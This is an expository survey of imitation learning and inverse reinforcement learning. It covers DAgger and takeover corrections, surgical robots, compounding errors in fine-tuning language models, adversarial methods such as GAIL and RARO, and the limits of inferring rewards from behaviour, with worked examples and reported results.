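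DAgger helped much less in a third experiment, where the task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous guess as part of the input. Cloning got 83.6% of the letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The previous guess is a small part of the input compared with the image of the letter, so a wrong guess has little effect on the next one. Corrections help most when a policy's own actions largely determine its next input.

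### When cloning alone is enough

DAgger needs an expert available throughout training, which is expensive and sometimes impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that under certain conditions cloning has no special penalty for long tasks, and that no method of asking the expert for corrections can do better in general.

The older bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations instead and work out how often the policy will err. They look at the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a whole run. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, it makes no difference to this probability which of them is acting, because their runs look the same until the first disagreement. With n demonstrations, training on the log loss keeps the probability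 below a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/n and does not depend on the length of the run. A run that contains a disagreement can cost at most R, the range of the total return. With probability 1 − δ, therefore,

expert's return − policy's return ≤ 8R × log(2 × number of candidate policies ÷ δ) ÷ n

Suppose the cart has enough demonstrations to keep the chance of any error in a run at about 10%. Over 100 steps, the error rate is about 0.1% per step, and a cart that never recovers loses 4.9 steps. Over 200 steps, the same 10% chance per run means an error rate of about 0.05% per step, and the cart loses 9.7 steps. Doubling the length roughly doubles the loss, whereas with a fixed error rate per step it would nearly quadruple the loss. If the cart earns a reward only for arriving, R is the same for both lengths and the bound does not grow.

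The result depends on four conditions:

- Training minimises the log loss.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, rather than a separate rule for each step.
- The candidate policies include the expert's own policy.
- The expert is deterministic, which means always doing the same thing in the same situation.

Most current systems meet the condition on parameters, and language models also meet the one on the loss. The other two often fail with human experts. A surgeon, for example, does not repeat a movement exactly. When the expert varies and every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length of the task. Asking for corrections does not prevent this in the worst case, but the growth becomes linear if errors are easy to recover from.

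The condition on candidate policies fails when the expert has information that the policy cannot observe. The Mario expert had access to the game's internal state, but the learner received only a coarse grid of the screen. The theory therefore does not apply to that game, and DAgger's strong results there do not contradict it. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to help in practice for reasons their assumptions leave out. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy's loss as a share of the possible reward did not grow with the length of the task. The experts were other trained networks, which are easier to copy than people.

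### Letting the expert take over

DAgger is also awkward for human experts. In the simplest version, a driver turns a steering wheel that is not connected to the car while the policy drives. People steer by reacting to what the car does, so they steer worse without that feedback. If the driver and the policy share control at random from moment to moment, the steering feels delayed. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is also dangerous.

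In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives a car until a human expert judges that it is getting into danger. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to a safe position and returns control. The program records the expert's actions only during these recoveries and adds them to the training data for the next policy.

The HG-DAgger experiment compares corrections with extra ordinary demonstrations on the task of weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from one policy cloned from 10,000 recorded actions, and each then received five more batches of about 2,000. The batches came from more ordinary driving for cloning, shared control for DAgger, and takeovers for HG-DAgger. The last HG-DAgger batch was smaller because the policy needed few takeovers by then. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more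 steadily than the other two.

Kelly and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a real car with simulated obstacles. In about a kilometre of test driving per method, the cloned policy left the road six times, the DAgger policy once and the HG-DAgger policy never. The cloned and DAgger policies each had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. They warn that this was too little driving for firm conclusions. The six departures are some evidence that corrections help more than more of the same driving, but the difference between one and none is no evidence of which kind of correction is better.

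They also found a way to predict danger. The policy was a group of networks, and the program recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the human took over. The danger threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) builds on this idea by using novelty and risk to decide when to call the expert, whose time is limited.

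Robotics researchers still use the method. *SurgeCount* (2026), which trains a two-armed robot to count surgical sponges, runs the current policy until it begins to fail. An operator then steers the robot back to a position it can recover from. The training set includes the operator's movements but not the policy's failing ones, because cloning would copy those too. All the systems compared were trained on these corrections, so the comparison does not measure how much the corrections helped.

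### A surgical robot that corrects itself

Gallbladder surgery is a hard test for cloning because it takes many steps and each depends on the ones before. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot to do one part of the operation, clipping and cutting the tubes that hold the organ. Earlier autonomous surgical robots mostly followed pre-programmed actions, according to Ars Technica's *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (2025).

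SRT-H has two policies, both trained by imitation. The first, a planner, runs every three seconds on the last five images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body). It outputs an instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder"; a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right"; and a flag that selects between them. The second policy turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement.

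According to the project's own page, *SRT-H* (2025), the people collecting the training data deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. The page reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000 short sequences from 17 hours of recordings.

The team tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, all removed from the animals, and it completed all 17 steps on each. Humans loaded clips and changed tools, but nobody corrected the robot. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per operation. If even one of those six errors would have made the operation fail when left uncorrected, a robot that copied demonstrations but could not recover would have failed most of the time. The ability to recover therefore probably matters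 more here than the accuracy of the first attempt.

In 95% of cases the planner correctly judged whether a correction was needed, but it picked the right one of 18 corrections only 70% of the time. This was good enough because it checked again three seconds later. If its errors were independent, it would choose wrongly twice in a row only 9% of the time.

Spoken corrections matter mainly for training and supervision. According to The Robot Report, a person can tell the robot to "move the left arm a bit to the left", and the robot learns from the correction. The project's page describes a stage of online language fine-tuning as DAgger for the planner. The expert corrects the robot with a sentence, which is quicker than taking over two robot arms. In the eight trials, however, the corrective instructions came from the planner itself.

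Eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, and the trials used organs on a table, which do not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) tested a similar approach in living animals. Its policy completed the appendix removal in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it touched any tissue. A surgeon placed the instruments and told the policy which phase of the operation it was in. The policy controlled the robot for 15 to 34 seconds and made five decisions per second, or about 75 to 170 in a row. Errors have less time to build up over such a short period than over a whole operation.

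### Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model trains on text an expert wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Experts' worked solutions rarely include a mistake and its correction, so a model that has just written 7 × 8 = 54 has been trained on few examples of what to do next. It will most likely continue with correct-looking steps that use the wrong number.

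The damage depends on the task. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which each output depends on the one before. Suppose a model lists whose turn it is in a two-player game, with a 1% chance of a slip at each turn. After a slip, every answer is wrong until another slip restores the correct order, so in a list of 100 turns about 29 are wrong. In a list of 100 unrelated facts, the same error rate would give one wrong answer.

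Language models meet two of Foster and colleagues' conditions, since they are trained with the log loss and use the same parameters for every token. They do not meet the condition that the expert be deterministic, because people answer the same question in different ways. In Foster and colleagues' simplified language experiments, the model's performance was largely independent of length, though less clearly than in the control tasks.

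### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Some researchers make the broader criticism that fine-tuning generalises poorly. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation environment. When the rules changed after training, the models trained by reinforcement learning adapted, while the fine-tuned ones did not. Changing the images instead of the rules gave a similar result. The paper uses "memorise" to mean learning the training rules too literally to cope with different ones, rather than storing the training examples word for word.

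The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of training had different effects on these tasks, but it does not show why. Reinforcement learning used a reward for correct results, which demonstrations do not supply, and trained the model on its own answers. It also started from a model that had already been fine-tuned, which the paper found necessary to make the output format stable. The results therefore support adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning more than replacing fine-tuning with it.

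*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, at least for models that handle both images and text, but attributes the gap to the training data. Filtering the fine-tuning data narrows it. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning relatively small models on a stronger model's answers sometimes matches or beats reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning could only memorise, better data should not help this much. However, the stronger model may have learned its skills through reinforcement learning, so the smaller models' results do not show that fine-tuning could have produced those skills from scratch.

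Reinforcement learning often filters its own data. Many methods compare several answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from a prompt if all the answers earn the same reward. With eight answers, a problem that the model solves half the time gives mixed results 99% of the time, compared with 8% for a problem that it solves 1% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on every demonstration, including those far beyond what the model can follow. This difference may account for part of the gap.

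The title's claim is too strong to hold in general. A more defensible claim is that demonstrations made under one rule contain little evidence about what should change under another. If every example in a card game counts the king as 10, neither a person nor a model can tell from the examples alone that the king's value might change. Training can supply that information through a reward that reflects the new rule or through demonstrations made under several rules.

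### Rewarding agreement with each step

Google's *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches for problems so hard that the model almost never reaches a correct answer. A verifier would give it nothing but zeros, and fine-tuning would make it copy every word of a solution it may not follow. The method works in four stages:

1. A stronger model writes a correct solution, and a program splits it into steps.
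2. Each training prompt contains the problem and the first few steps. A solution with six steps gives five such prompts.
3. The model reasons in its own words and then writes the next step.
4. The reward is the similarity between the model's step and the expert's. The reasoning before it earns nothing directly.

The model gets a useful signal on every step, even if it could never solve the whole problem, and it can develop its own way of thinking. However, similarity to the expert's step is a proxy for correctness, with the same weakness as BLEU. "Multiply both sides by 3" and "multiply both sides by −3" are about 98% alike by a count of matching characters, but only one can be right. A correct step that uses a different method from the expert's may also score badly.

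The method also only partly solves the problem of compounding errors. The model practises on its own reasoning within a step, but the earlier steps in each prompt come from the expert. So, unlike a policy trained with DAgger, it never has to continue from a wrong step of its own.

### Signs that cloning is failing

The most useful check is to compare the policy's error rate on demonstrations kept out of training with its error rate on situations from its own runs, where the expert supplies the right actions. An error rate of 1% on the demonstrations and 12% on the policy's own runs points to distribution shift. If both are 12%, the policy has not learned to copy the expert even in familiar situations, and the designer should fix that before collecting corrections.

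| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy predicts new demonstrations well but fails in its own runs | Distribution shift | Corrections in situations the policy reached, by DAgger or by takeover |
| More demonstrations no longer reduce failures | The demonstrations are nearly identical | Demonstrations that start from varied and bad positions |
| The policy gets stuck in the same place again and again | The expert never got stuck there | Demonstrations of the way out |
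| The policy predicts even new demonstrations badly | Too few examples, too simple a policy, or missing information | More examples, a larger network, or the observations that the expert used |
| The policy takes a middle course between two good actions | The expert varies and the loss averages the actions | A policy that can give separate probabilities to several actions |
| The policy fails when the rules change | The demonstrations cover only one set of rules | Demonstrations under several sets of rules, or reinforcement learning with a reward that reflects the new ones |

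Takeovers work only if the expert can spot the danger and react in time, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. When a mistake causes harm faster than a person can respond, it is safer to stage the bad positions in advance and demonstrate how to recover from them, as the SRT-H team did.

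## Inferring the reward behind an expert's behaviour

Corrections help keep a copied policy on course, but they don't reveal what the expert was trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover that aim by searching for a reward function that would explain the expert's policy, or demonstrations of it.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this problem in 2000. They assumed that the expert's policy is the best possible one for some unknown reward, so a reward function counts as an explanation if no other policy would earn more under it. In the notation of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the condition is

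r · (d_expert − d) ≥ 0 for every d that some policy could produce

Here d lists the share of time a policy spends on each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. The list r gives the reward for each combination, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of 0 for everything meets the condition, because every policy then earns 0 and none beats the expert. Any other constant also works if all runs have the same length. A constant reward is useless as an explanation because it fits every possible behaviour. Kim and colleagues point out that a solver may still return one unless the designer rules it out.

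Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged too. So does *reward shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell analysed in 1999:

new reward = old reward + Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

Φ can be any rule that gives each situation a number. (If later rewards count for less, Φ of the next situation gets the same discount.) Over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. For example, the warehouse cart loses 1 point per step and earns 10 at the charger, so its two steps on the short aisle are worth −1 and 9. If Φ is 5 inside the short aisle and 0 elsewhere, they are worth 4 and 4. The total is still 8, and nobody watching the cart could tell which of the two reward functions it had learned from.

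Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by preferring rewards under which the expert's action is much better than the next best one, and by penalising large rewards. This rules out the constant reward. But the rule reflects what the designer finds plausible, and the expert may well have had a reward under which several actions were nearly as good as the best one.

### Matching the expert's features

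In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity by aiming for a policy that does as well as the expert's under the true reward, whatever that is. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of a situation such as a car's speed. A policy's average return is then the same weighted sum of its average features, so two policies with equal average features earn equal average returns.

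Suppose we describe a car's driving by two features, progress along the road and lane crossings. The expert averages 0.8 on progress and 0.1 on lane crossings. The learner has a fast policy that averages 1.0 and 0.2, and a cautious policy that averages 0.6 and 0.0. If it picks between them with equal probability before each trip, its averages match the expert's. If each unit of progress earns 1 point and each unit of lane crossings loses 1, both the expert and the learner earn 0.7 points. If the penalty for lane crossings is 5 points instead, both earn 0.3, so the learner does as well as the expert without knowing the penalty.

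Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a mixture in five steps:

1. Average the features over the expert's demonstrations, and start a collection with any policy.
2. Find the weights, as a list of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over the best policy in the collection.
3. If this lead is below a chosen tolerance ε, go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, use the weights as a reward, train a new policy on it by ordinary reinforcement learning, add the policy to the collection and return to step 2.
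5. Mix the collected policies so that their average features come as close as possible to the expert's.

Suppose the car can learn only the fast and cautious policies, and it starts with the cautious one. The expert scores 0.2 higher than the cautious policy on progress and 0.1 higher on lane crossings, so step 2 gives progress a weight of 0.89 and lane crossings a weight of 0.45. The fast policy does best under these weights, so the algorithm adds it to the collection. The expert lies halfway between the two policies, so no weights put the expert ahead of both, and the algorithm mixes them equally. The mixture matches the expert, even though the weights treated lane crossings as desirable. Abbeel and Ng's method therefore produces a good policy, but its weights are not a reliable guide to the expert's values.

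If the mixture's features are within ε of the expert's, its return is also within ε of the expert's, as long as the true weight vector has length at most 1. This guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. For example, suppose a passenger gets sick on every trip with more than 0.15 lane crossings. The expert always drives at 0.1 and never makes the passenger sick, but the mixture does so on half its trips. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the designer left out of the features, such as the distance to cyclists.

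### Maximum entropy inference

Many different policies can have the same average features, and feature matching gives no reason to choose one over another. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Brian Ziebart and colleagues resolved this in 2008. Of all the probability distributions over runs that match the expert's features, Ziebart's method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. When every action has a certain result, this distribution has the form

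P(run) = exp(θ · f) ÷ sum of exp(θ · f′) over all possible runs

where f lists the run's total features, f′ those of each possible run, and θ the weights of the reward. This is the formula for reward-rational choice, with whole runs as the options and β fixed at 1, so a single slip in a demonstration does not rule out the true reward.

The learner looks for the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable, which means maximising the sum of log P(run) over them. It starts with arbitrary weights and repeats three steps. It works backwards from the end of a run to find the policy that the current weights imply, works forwards to find how often that policy visits each situation, and then changes the weights by

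expert's average features − the current policy's expected features

When the difference reaches zero, the features match.

Suppose the expert in the car example takes the fast run three times in four and the cautious run otherwise, which gives average features of 0.9 and 0.15. With both weights at zero, the learner's model gives each run a probability of 50%, so its expected features are 0.8 and 0.1. The expert's averages are higher by 0.1 and 0.05, so both weights rise. They settle near 2.2 for progress and 1.1 for lane crossings, which gives the fast run a probability of 75%.

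But weights of 5.0 and −4.5 also give the fast run a 75% probability. Maximum entropy determines which policy to use, but more than one reward can still fit the demonstrations. The first set of weights gives a run with 0.6 progress and 0.2 lane crossings a higher reward than the cautious run, while the second gives it a lower one. If that run had been available and the expert had avoided it, we could have used the demonstrations to choose between the two sets. Varied demonstrations are therefore more useful here than repeated ones.

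### The adversarial form

The sum over all possible runs is manageable on a small road map, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about 10^470 different answers of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to add up. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, estimate the sum from answers that the current policy writes. They weight each answer by exp(its reward) divided by the policy's probability of writing it, to correct for the policy writing some answers more often than others. They also show that learning a reward in this way is equivalent to training a classifier to distinguish the expert's runs from the policy's.

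Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had built an imitation method around such a classifier in 2016. In their *generative adversarial imitation learning*, or GAIL, a network called the discriminator estimates D, the probability that a given pair of situation and action came from the expert. The discriminator tries to maximise, and the policy to minimise,

average of log D over the expert's pairs + average of log(1 − D) over the policy's pairs − λ × entropy of the policy

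The last term rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, and λ sets how much this counts. Training alternates between the two networks. The policy acts, the discriminator learns to separate its pairs from the expert's, and the policy then learns by reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D) as its reward. For a given policy, the best discriminator gives

D = expert's frequency ÷ (expert's frequency + policy's frequency)

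If the expert visits a pair four times as often as the policy, D is 0.8 and the reward is 1.6. If the policy has drifted somewhere the expert never goes, D is near 0 and so is the reward. The policy therefore learns to avoid drifting and to return when it drifts, which behaviour cloning does not teach. Unlike DAgger, GAIL needs no further help from the expert once the demonstrations are recorded, but it has to run the policy in the environment or a simulator during training.

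If training succeeds completely, the policy is indistinguishable from the expert and D is one half everywhere. The final reward is then constant, so it cannot explain the expert's behaviour. GAIL trains a policy with a changing reward and does not produce a reusable reward function. Justin Fu and colleagues later gave the discriminator a different structure, in *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, so that a usable reward remains after training.

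### RARO: learning to reason from expert answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the adversarial form to train language models on tasks that have expert answers but no verifier. The method is called Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO).

They begin with the usual aim of making the expert's answers as probable as possible. For a model that reasons before it answers, calculating this probability means adding up every chain of reasoning that could lead to the answer, which is impossible in practice. A learned reward r avoids the sum. Under a KL penalty with price β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

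starting policy's probability × exp(r ÷ β)

To make the expert's answers likely under this policy, we change the reward function so that r rises on the expert's answers and falls on the policy's. Ziebart's method changes its weights by the same kind of difference between the expert and the policy.

In the simplest version, a critic looks at one answer and guesses whether it came from the expert. This gets harder as the policy improves, and when the two are equally good the critic can only guess at random. RARO's critic instead sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and says which is the expert's or declares a tie. One round of training goes as follows:

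1. The policy reasons about each question and writes 16 answers.
2. The critic, which also reasons before deciding, compares each answer with the expert's.
3. The policy earns 1 if the critic takes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. The critic practises on pairs of answers and earns 1 for identifying the expert's, 0.55 for a tie (0.5 in the poetry task) and 0 otherwise. Half of its pairs come from the current round and half from a *replay buffer* that stores all earlier ones.
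5. A single language model plays both roles, and one update improves it at both.

The tie option reduces noise in the policy's reward. Because the critic earns 0.55 for a tie, it gains by naming an answer only if it is more than 55% sure. A policy that has caught up with the expert then earns a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. In the mathematics experiment, the critic declared a tie about 70% of the time after roughly 150 steps. The derivation above covers only the critic that sees one answer, so only experiments support the use of pairs and ties.

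Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5, a family of open models that had no special training in reasoning. The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

| Task | Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Training on a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct | 1.5 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, correct | 1.5 | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, correct | 3 | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
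| DeepMath, correct | 7 | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, wins against the expert's | 7 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | No verifier exists |

In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a verifier gave. It learned to try combinations one by one and check each result, while the fine-tuned model answered without searching. With 256 tokens of reasoning, RARO was less accurate than the fine-tuned model (33.1% against 40.7%), but its accuracy rose to 61.3% with 4,096 tokens, while the fine-tuned model's stayed the same.

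The search is crude. In one published example, the model needs 20 attempts to reach the target of 24 with 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)). Along the way, it wrongly labels 36 and 50 "too low" and tries the same expression twice. It succeeds because it keeps generating expressions and correctly identifies one that equals 24.

DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 varied mathematics problems, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. At all three model sizes, RARO achieved between 55% and 60% of the improvement gained by training with a verifier. The next best method without a verifier, which rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable, reached 49.3% accuracy with the largest model. After training, when the largest model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the critic picked one in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from about 58% to 68%.

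The comparison with fine-tuning somewhat overstates RARO's advantage. Cai and colleagues removed the worked solutions that come with DeepMath and trained every method on the final answers alone. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to answer without reasoning, so its score is weak evidence of what fine-tuning on full solutions would achieve. The mathematical demonstrations are also close to answer keys. If a problem has one correct answer and both answers in a pair agree, the critic can declare a tie without solving the problem. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers, and the researchers discarded the problems it could not solve, which required checking its answers.

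Poetry is a better test of the intended use. The experts' work was about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the results, comparing the model's poem with the original for 256 prompts. A win rate of 25.0% corresponds to 64 poems. This is strong evidence that RARO taught the model more than fine-tuning did about GPT-5's criteria for judging poems. No human readers took part, so how far they would agree is unknown. The rewards and validation scores fluctuated during training but rose overall.

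Cai and colleagues removed one component of RARO at a time, testing the smallest model on DeepMath. Accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without the replay buffer, to 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, to 36.9% with a critic that saw one answer at a time, and to 38.6% without ties. Using separate models for the policy and critic gave 39.4%, a drop small enough to be chance. Without the buffer, RARO did no better than fine-tuning, which got 35.7%, and the policy kept returning to old tricks once the critic could no longer detect them.

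Each RARO training step took 15% longer than with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO also needed more steps. Nobody has reported results for models larger than 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Like GAIL, RARO mainly produces a policy. Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from the critic, which may also pick very different answers at different points in training.

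### Inferring rewards within a chain of reasoning

While RARO evaluates finished answers, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tries to learn a reward for the reasoning itself from demonstrations that include it. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability D that each token belongs to good reasoning, and uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

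A classifier that separates expert text from policy text could succeed by recognising the expert's style. To prevent this, R-AIRL also counts the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert. The bad examples are policy reasoning with a different answer and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, so both the good and bad examples include both styles.

The classifier can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. Scoring only the last token worked best for training, and beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it beat fine-tuning by 14 to 16 points with all three models. The other four wins, on medical and general science questions, were by 0.4 to 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error. With one model, scoring every token reduced GSM8K accuracy to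 38.4%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning and 85.8% for scoring only the last token.

Rewards for individual tokens can help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. The best model found the right stretch of 15 tokens 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% for guessing. The classifier had trained on solutions with inserted errors, so mistakes that people or models make naturally may be harder to find.

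RARO and R-AIRL suit different tasks. R-AIRL needs the expert's reasoning and a final answer that a program can compare with the expert's, so the expert's answer works much like an answer key. It could not have used the poems, which have no final answer. When answers can be compared, it gives more detailed feedback than RARO. An inferred reward can be useful even where a verifier exists. Wu and colleagues, who also reward individual tokens, combine the learned reward with a verifier in their main experiments. This combination averaged 41.6% on five mathematics tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.4% for the verifier alone.

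### Behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how the expert turns aims into actions. Ng and Russell assume perfect choices, Ziebart assumes random errors that are rarer when they lose more reward, and RARO's critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer even when the policy's answer is better. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that no amount of behaviour can test such an assumption.

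They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. Suppose a driver always steers the warehouse cart to the charger by the short aisle. She may want it charged and plan well, she may want it to run flat and always do the opposite of what would serve her aim, or she may have no aim and follow a fixed habit. With a suitable planner, each explanation predicts the same action in every situation, so more demonstrations will never show which one is right.

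Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest account does not help the learner, because some of the absurd accounts are nearly as simple as any account can be. A true description of a person would have to include all of her biases and limitations, which probably makes it more complicated than the absurd ones. A learner that favours simple accounts is therefore likely to choose a false one.

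The argument is sound, but it applies only to learners that have nothing to go on except behaviour and a preference for simpler explanations. People also use assumptions about one another. When a chess player gives away her queen and groans, her opponent concludes that she made a mistake, because he assumes that players want to win and that groans express regret. A designer can build similar assumptions into a learner. Ghosal and colleagues did so when they measured β by giving people a known reward, which left only the planner to infer. Their approach assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake when pursuing their own aims as when pursuing an assigned one. This is plausible for mistakes caused by slippery controls, but less so for decisions about their own health.

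### How much a wrong model of the expert matters

Every practical model of human error is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much this distorts the inferred reward. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and a sequel the following year. They examined the three usual assumptions about the expert: that she is optimal, that her errors follow the exponential formula action by action, and that she maximises entropy along with reward. They also examined the assumed discount rate, which is how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. They concluded that even a very mild departure from the assumed model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

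A learner that assumes the wrong discount rate can misjudge what the expert values. Suppose a driver can reach a slow charger worth 10 points in two steps or a fast one worth 12 points in six. If she discounts by 10% per step, the slow charger is worth 8.1 points to her at the start and the fast one 6.4, so she chooses the slow one. A learner that assumes no discounting concludes that she values the slow charger at least as much as the fast one. If both chargers are later the same distance away, the driver would choose the fast one, but the learner has no reason to.

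Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2023). They too could construct small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but they also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. Their experiments on simulated and human data supported this. In the charger example, suppose the driver discounts by 5% and the learner assumes 4%. She still chooses the slow charger, and the learner concludes that the fast one is worth at most 1.18 times as much, slightly below the true ratio of 1.2.

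The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate describe what can happen if nothing limits the form of the expert's errors, while Hong and colleagues describe what happens if the errors are reasonably well behaved. Which applies to a given expert is an empirical question. In either case, it is worth improving the model of the expert, and a designer should repeat the inference with several plausible models. If those models lead to different actions, the demonstrations are not enough to determine what to do.

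### Learning from several imperfect experts

Real demonstrations often come from several people, each good at some parts of the task and bad at others. Maximum entropy inference handles such data poorly because it tends to give a high reward to whatever occurs often, including common mistakes. Kim and colleagues replace the detailed model of error with a single number ε for each demonstrator, an upper limit on how far that person's return falls short of the best possible. A reward function r remains a candidate only if

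best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ ε

holds for every demonstrator.

Suppose one driver always uses the fast policy from the car example and another always uses the cautious one. The reward is progress minus w times lane crossings, with w unknown, so the fast driver earns 1 − 0.2w and the cautious one earns 0.6. If each driver earns at most 0.1 less than the best policy, w is at most 2.5 based on the fast driver and at least 1.5 based on the cautious one. Neither driver needs to be optimal for these bounds to hold. Further demonstrators can narrow the range but never widen it. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can identify the rewards under which the best policy is optimal, even if none of them comes close to that policy.

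Several candidate rewards usually remain, and a constant reward can be one of them. Kim and colleagues then choose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators' score and the score of a policy known to be worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. A constant reward gives both the same score, so it is rejected whenever another candidate scores the demonstrators higher.

They tested the method in a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward falls short of the best policy under the inferred reward, when both are scored by the inferred reward, so 0 is perfect. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for maximum entropy. With 20, it was 0.043 and 0.550. The extra 19 demonstrators barely improved maximum entropy's result because nearly all the demonstrators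 walked past any given shortcut.

A second experiment used a language model with five arithmetic tools and five demonstrators, each able to use only one tool correctly. On any given tool, four of the five demonstrators were wrong. The inferred reward had to rank a fully correct answer above one with a mistake. Kim and colleagues' method succeeded 75% of the time with all five demonstrators and 70% on average across one to five demonstrators. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

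These results show clearly what goes wrong when a method treats common behaviour as good behaviour. They are weaker evidence about human experts, because the demonstrations all came from programs that made few of the same mistakes. Comparing experts cannot reveal a mistake they all make, such as every driver missing the same shortcut.

Sometimes a designer has a few demonstrations from a known expert and many recordings of people whose skill is unknown. Audiffren and colleagues fit a maximum entropy model to the expert's runs and use the other recordings to show which kinds of run are common. Their algorithm penalises giving very different rewards to similar runs. It did better than maximum entropy alone in a driving simulator and two grid worlds. They warn that it can do worse if the other people rarely behave like the expert.

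When an expert is still learning, we can infer little about her aims from her early mistakes, but perhaps a lot from how she improves. In *Learning from a Learner* (2019), Alexis Jacq and colleagues inferred the reward from how a learner's policy changed from one stage to the next. Kim and colleagues' approach can probably handle such an expert too, by treating each stage as a separate demonstrator with a smaller ε than the one before. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test, in which each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last. Their method's shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while that of maximum entropy fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

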